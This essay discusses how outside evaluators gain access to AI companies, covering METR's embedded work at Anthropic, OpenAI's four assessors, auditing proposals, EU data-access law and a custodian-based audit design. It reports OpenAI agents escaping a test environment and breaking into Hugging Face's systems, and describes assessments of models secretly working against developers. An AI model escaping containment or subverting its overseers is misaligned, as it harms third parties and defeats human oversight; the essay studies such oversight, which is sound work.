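Evaluators can use remote queries only to answer questions they already know to ask. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It argues that some of the most severe risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and that these risks depend on the company's own monitoring. Evaluators have to see how the company works to examine these risks.

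Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead show the evidence to METR, which would publish its own conclusions.

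Anthropic's terms for METR are generous by the standards of the field. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

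*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

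METR could disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the public version said AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and said a higher figure was plausible, so readers of the public version could not have known how close the judgement was. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

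*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it is not too close to the company to criticise it. But the objection about authority remains, because nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do after a truly damaging report.

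Payment from AI companies is a smaller problem for METR than for some other evaluators. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

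### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. They have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
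- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks that Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contract for OpenAI and that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't "employee-like", and is unusually frank about the conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on every request for more access, and can ask for any non-public information to be redacted. Transluce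 will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It can, however, report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Separate rules cover conversations with employees. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and criticised the lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied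 that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These arrangements are still better than those for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, in which the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues describe that inquiry as the only external investigation of the incident.

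| | People and time | Scope | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Information in narrow categories set beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Four agreed claims about subversion by models | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
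| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Three people for six days | Seven agreed questions | Any non-public information |

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will have nearly thirty times as many working days as the three investigators had. But more time won't help with questions outside the agreed scope. Investigators need the right to pursue new questions that arise during their work, because the cause of an incident may be something nobody suspected at the start.

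No law forced OpenAI to accept a fuller inquiry. Goyal and colleagues explain that the breach didn't even trigger mandatory reporting in California, because the state limits critical safety incidents to certain cases involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. These assessments may reveal a lot about whether a model deceives its developers, but they weren't designed to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups of users. Testing for this requires the kind of access that registries provide, and embedded evaluators have not yet shown that an AI company will grant it.

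### Proposals and legal rights

The fullest plan for outside access is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It proposes giving auditors secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to what they are trying to establish. It defines four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. The second, which it recommends as the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and relies less on what the company says. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

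To protect secrets, they suggest letting only part of the audit team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive even for that arrangement and report to the auditors. This could work well for a huge log, but if the company supplies the system, the auditors again have to trust the company. The auditors should at least choose the system themselves and test it on records whose contents they already know.

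Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summarised or redacted report and give the full text to the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would probably gain work from the plan. The comparison with financial auditing is still fair, because companies already show outside accountants information they would not publish.

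The European Union has gone further by giving some researchers a legal route to company data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can require a very large online platform or search engine to open internal data to vetted researchers. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the company's measures against them. A company can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

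That is close to what an evaluator of an AI company would need, though a commercial audit firm would not qualify. The law also applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which generally must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Evaluators therefore cannot use it to obtain a chatbot's conversation logs unless the Commission designates the service.

Researchers have been able to request non-public data only since 29 October 2025, so they have had little time to finish any research with it. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that is already public, which is a weaker right under Article 40. The fine is evidence that the Commission will enforce the article, but not that outsiders can obtain damaging findings from a company's confidential records.

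### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to be careful with user conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and language models can now identify some authors from text without names. The UK government's case study of PySyft nevertheless says that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Beers and Toner say more cautiously that companies can't use them as conclusive excuses. Even this weaker claim is easier to defend for statistics than for text. The Dailymotion researchers needed only statistics about videos, but someone investigating why a chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking medication may have to read the conversation.

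An AI company could let a few vetted people read such conversations in a trusted research environment, as registries do with millions of records that nobody can publish. It would therefore be unreasonable to refuse all access because evaluators cannot publish the conversations.

The security objection is that every additional organisation with access gives attackers another target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. The incidents are a reason to keep the company's data off evaluators' own computers, which is one advantage of having them work on-site with company equipment, but they aren't a reason to refuse access altogether.

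A company may also want time to fix a weakness before an evaluator publishes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among OpenAI's principles for outside assessors. The delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit the next day. It makes less sense for a chatbot that flatters its users, because publication would warn them without helping an attacker. Transluce makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It reports security holes to the developer first, much as cybersecurity researchers do, and treats most behavioural flaws as a separate category. In either case, the contract needs a fixed deadline, or the company could delay publication by never finishing the repair.

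Trade secrets are the hardest of the three. A description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors catch up, and if faster AI development is dangerous, the public also has an interest in keeping it secret. But some information is less secret than companies suggest. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary access through a developer interface, which companies sell, can let people copy a model's abilities or extract training data.

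When a redaction is necessary, the public has to trust the evaluator's account of the evidence. A second evaluator could reduce that dependence by reading the full report and stating whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. This would be particularly useful for METR's assessment of Anthropic, because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second review would cost far less than repeating the assessment and would reveal the redacted information to only a few more people.

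### A version modelled on registries

Most of these problems are easier to solve if an independent custodian, rather than the company, controls the records during the audit. The custodian could be a statistical office, a university that already runs a trusted research environment, or a new public body. It would approve projects, run the evaluators' code and check the results, and the company could not dismiss it for releasing unfavorable results.

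Moving every conversation to the custodian would create a second copy, and UK Biobank's experience shows how hard it is to keep track of copies. It would be better to leave the full log on the company's machines and transfer only the records an audit needs, for a limited time. The company could then tamper with the log before transferring any records. To make tampering detectable, the company could send the custodian a digital fingerprint of each day's log soon after midnight, before anyone knew what an evaluator would ask. Users have the right to delete conversations, so the company would need to fingerprint records individually and document each deletion.

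Fingerprints can't show that the log was complete to begin with. Evaluators could check this by planting conversations, which they would hold as ordinary users and then look for in the log. If the company had left out a random 1% of conversations, 300 planted ones would reveal a gap about 95% of the time. A company that wanted to mislead would more likely leave out the bad answers, and then only planted conversations with bad answers would help. If the company had removed half of all bad answers, five such conversations would reveal the gap about 97% of the time, but the evaluator might need to hold hundreds of conversations to get those five.

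The rules for releasing results should be public and fixed before the code runs. For example, an evaluator might want to know how often a chatbot tells people with chest pain that they don't need urgent help. The custodian finds 40,000 conversations about chest pain, and the chatbot gave dangerous advice in 600 of them (1.5%). It did so in 60 of 1,500 conversations in one minority language (4%), and in four of 90 in a rarer language.

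With a minimum count of ten, the custodian would withhold the last figure or combine it with other small languages. The company should have no part in that decision, because it concerns privacy. The company might object that competitors could learn from the figure of 40,000 how many people use its product for medical questions, and that the 4% is commercially sensitive. The first objection is reasonable, and the evaluator could meet it by publishing percentages and margins of error instead of counts. The second should fail, because a competitor can't copy anything from an error rate.

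Different people have to check the report for private user data and for company secrets. If one person does both, they can remove an embarrassing result and cite user privacy, a reason few readers will question. The company should have to name the exact passage it wants removed, the kind of secret it contains and the harm that publication would cause. A reviewer with no stake in the company would then decide within, say, fifteen working days. If the company missed its own deadline for objecting, the passage would stay in. The published report should give the number of redactions on each ground and list any questions that the company or the custodian refused to let the evaluator ask.

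Both sides also need somewhere to appeal. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early warning signs that the foundation isn't exercising enough oversight. A regulator would be a better place to appeal, as under the Digital Services Act. So would the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, a non-profit body whose standards would need government approval. Whoever hears the appeal has to read the unredacted text to judge whether the redactions were justified.

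This arrangement would cost more than a contract between one company and one evaluator. A levy on large AI companies could pay for the custodian, so that no single company was its main funder. The custodian would need staff who understand AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A custodian could make tests easier to repeat by keeping the code and the selection rules, so that another evaluator could run the same test on next year's conversations.

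The incident logs would need a different procedure, because what they show can't be released as counts. The custodian could secure a copy within hours of an incident, before the company had decided what to say about it. Investigators would then read the original log, write an account of the incident and submit it for the same two separate checks. They should also be able to test the model involved, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do.

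A company has little reason to accept all this voluntarily. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that even Anthropic, which has opened its offices to METR, declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. Beers and Toner point to a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A similar law for AI companies could let the custodian approve a question even if the company did not want it asked.
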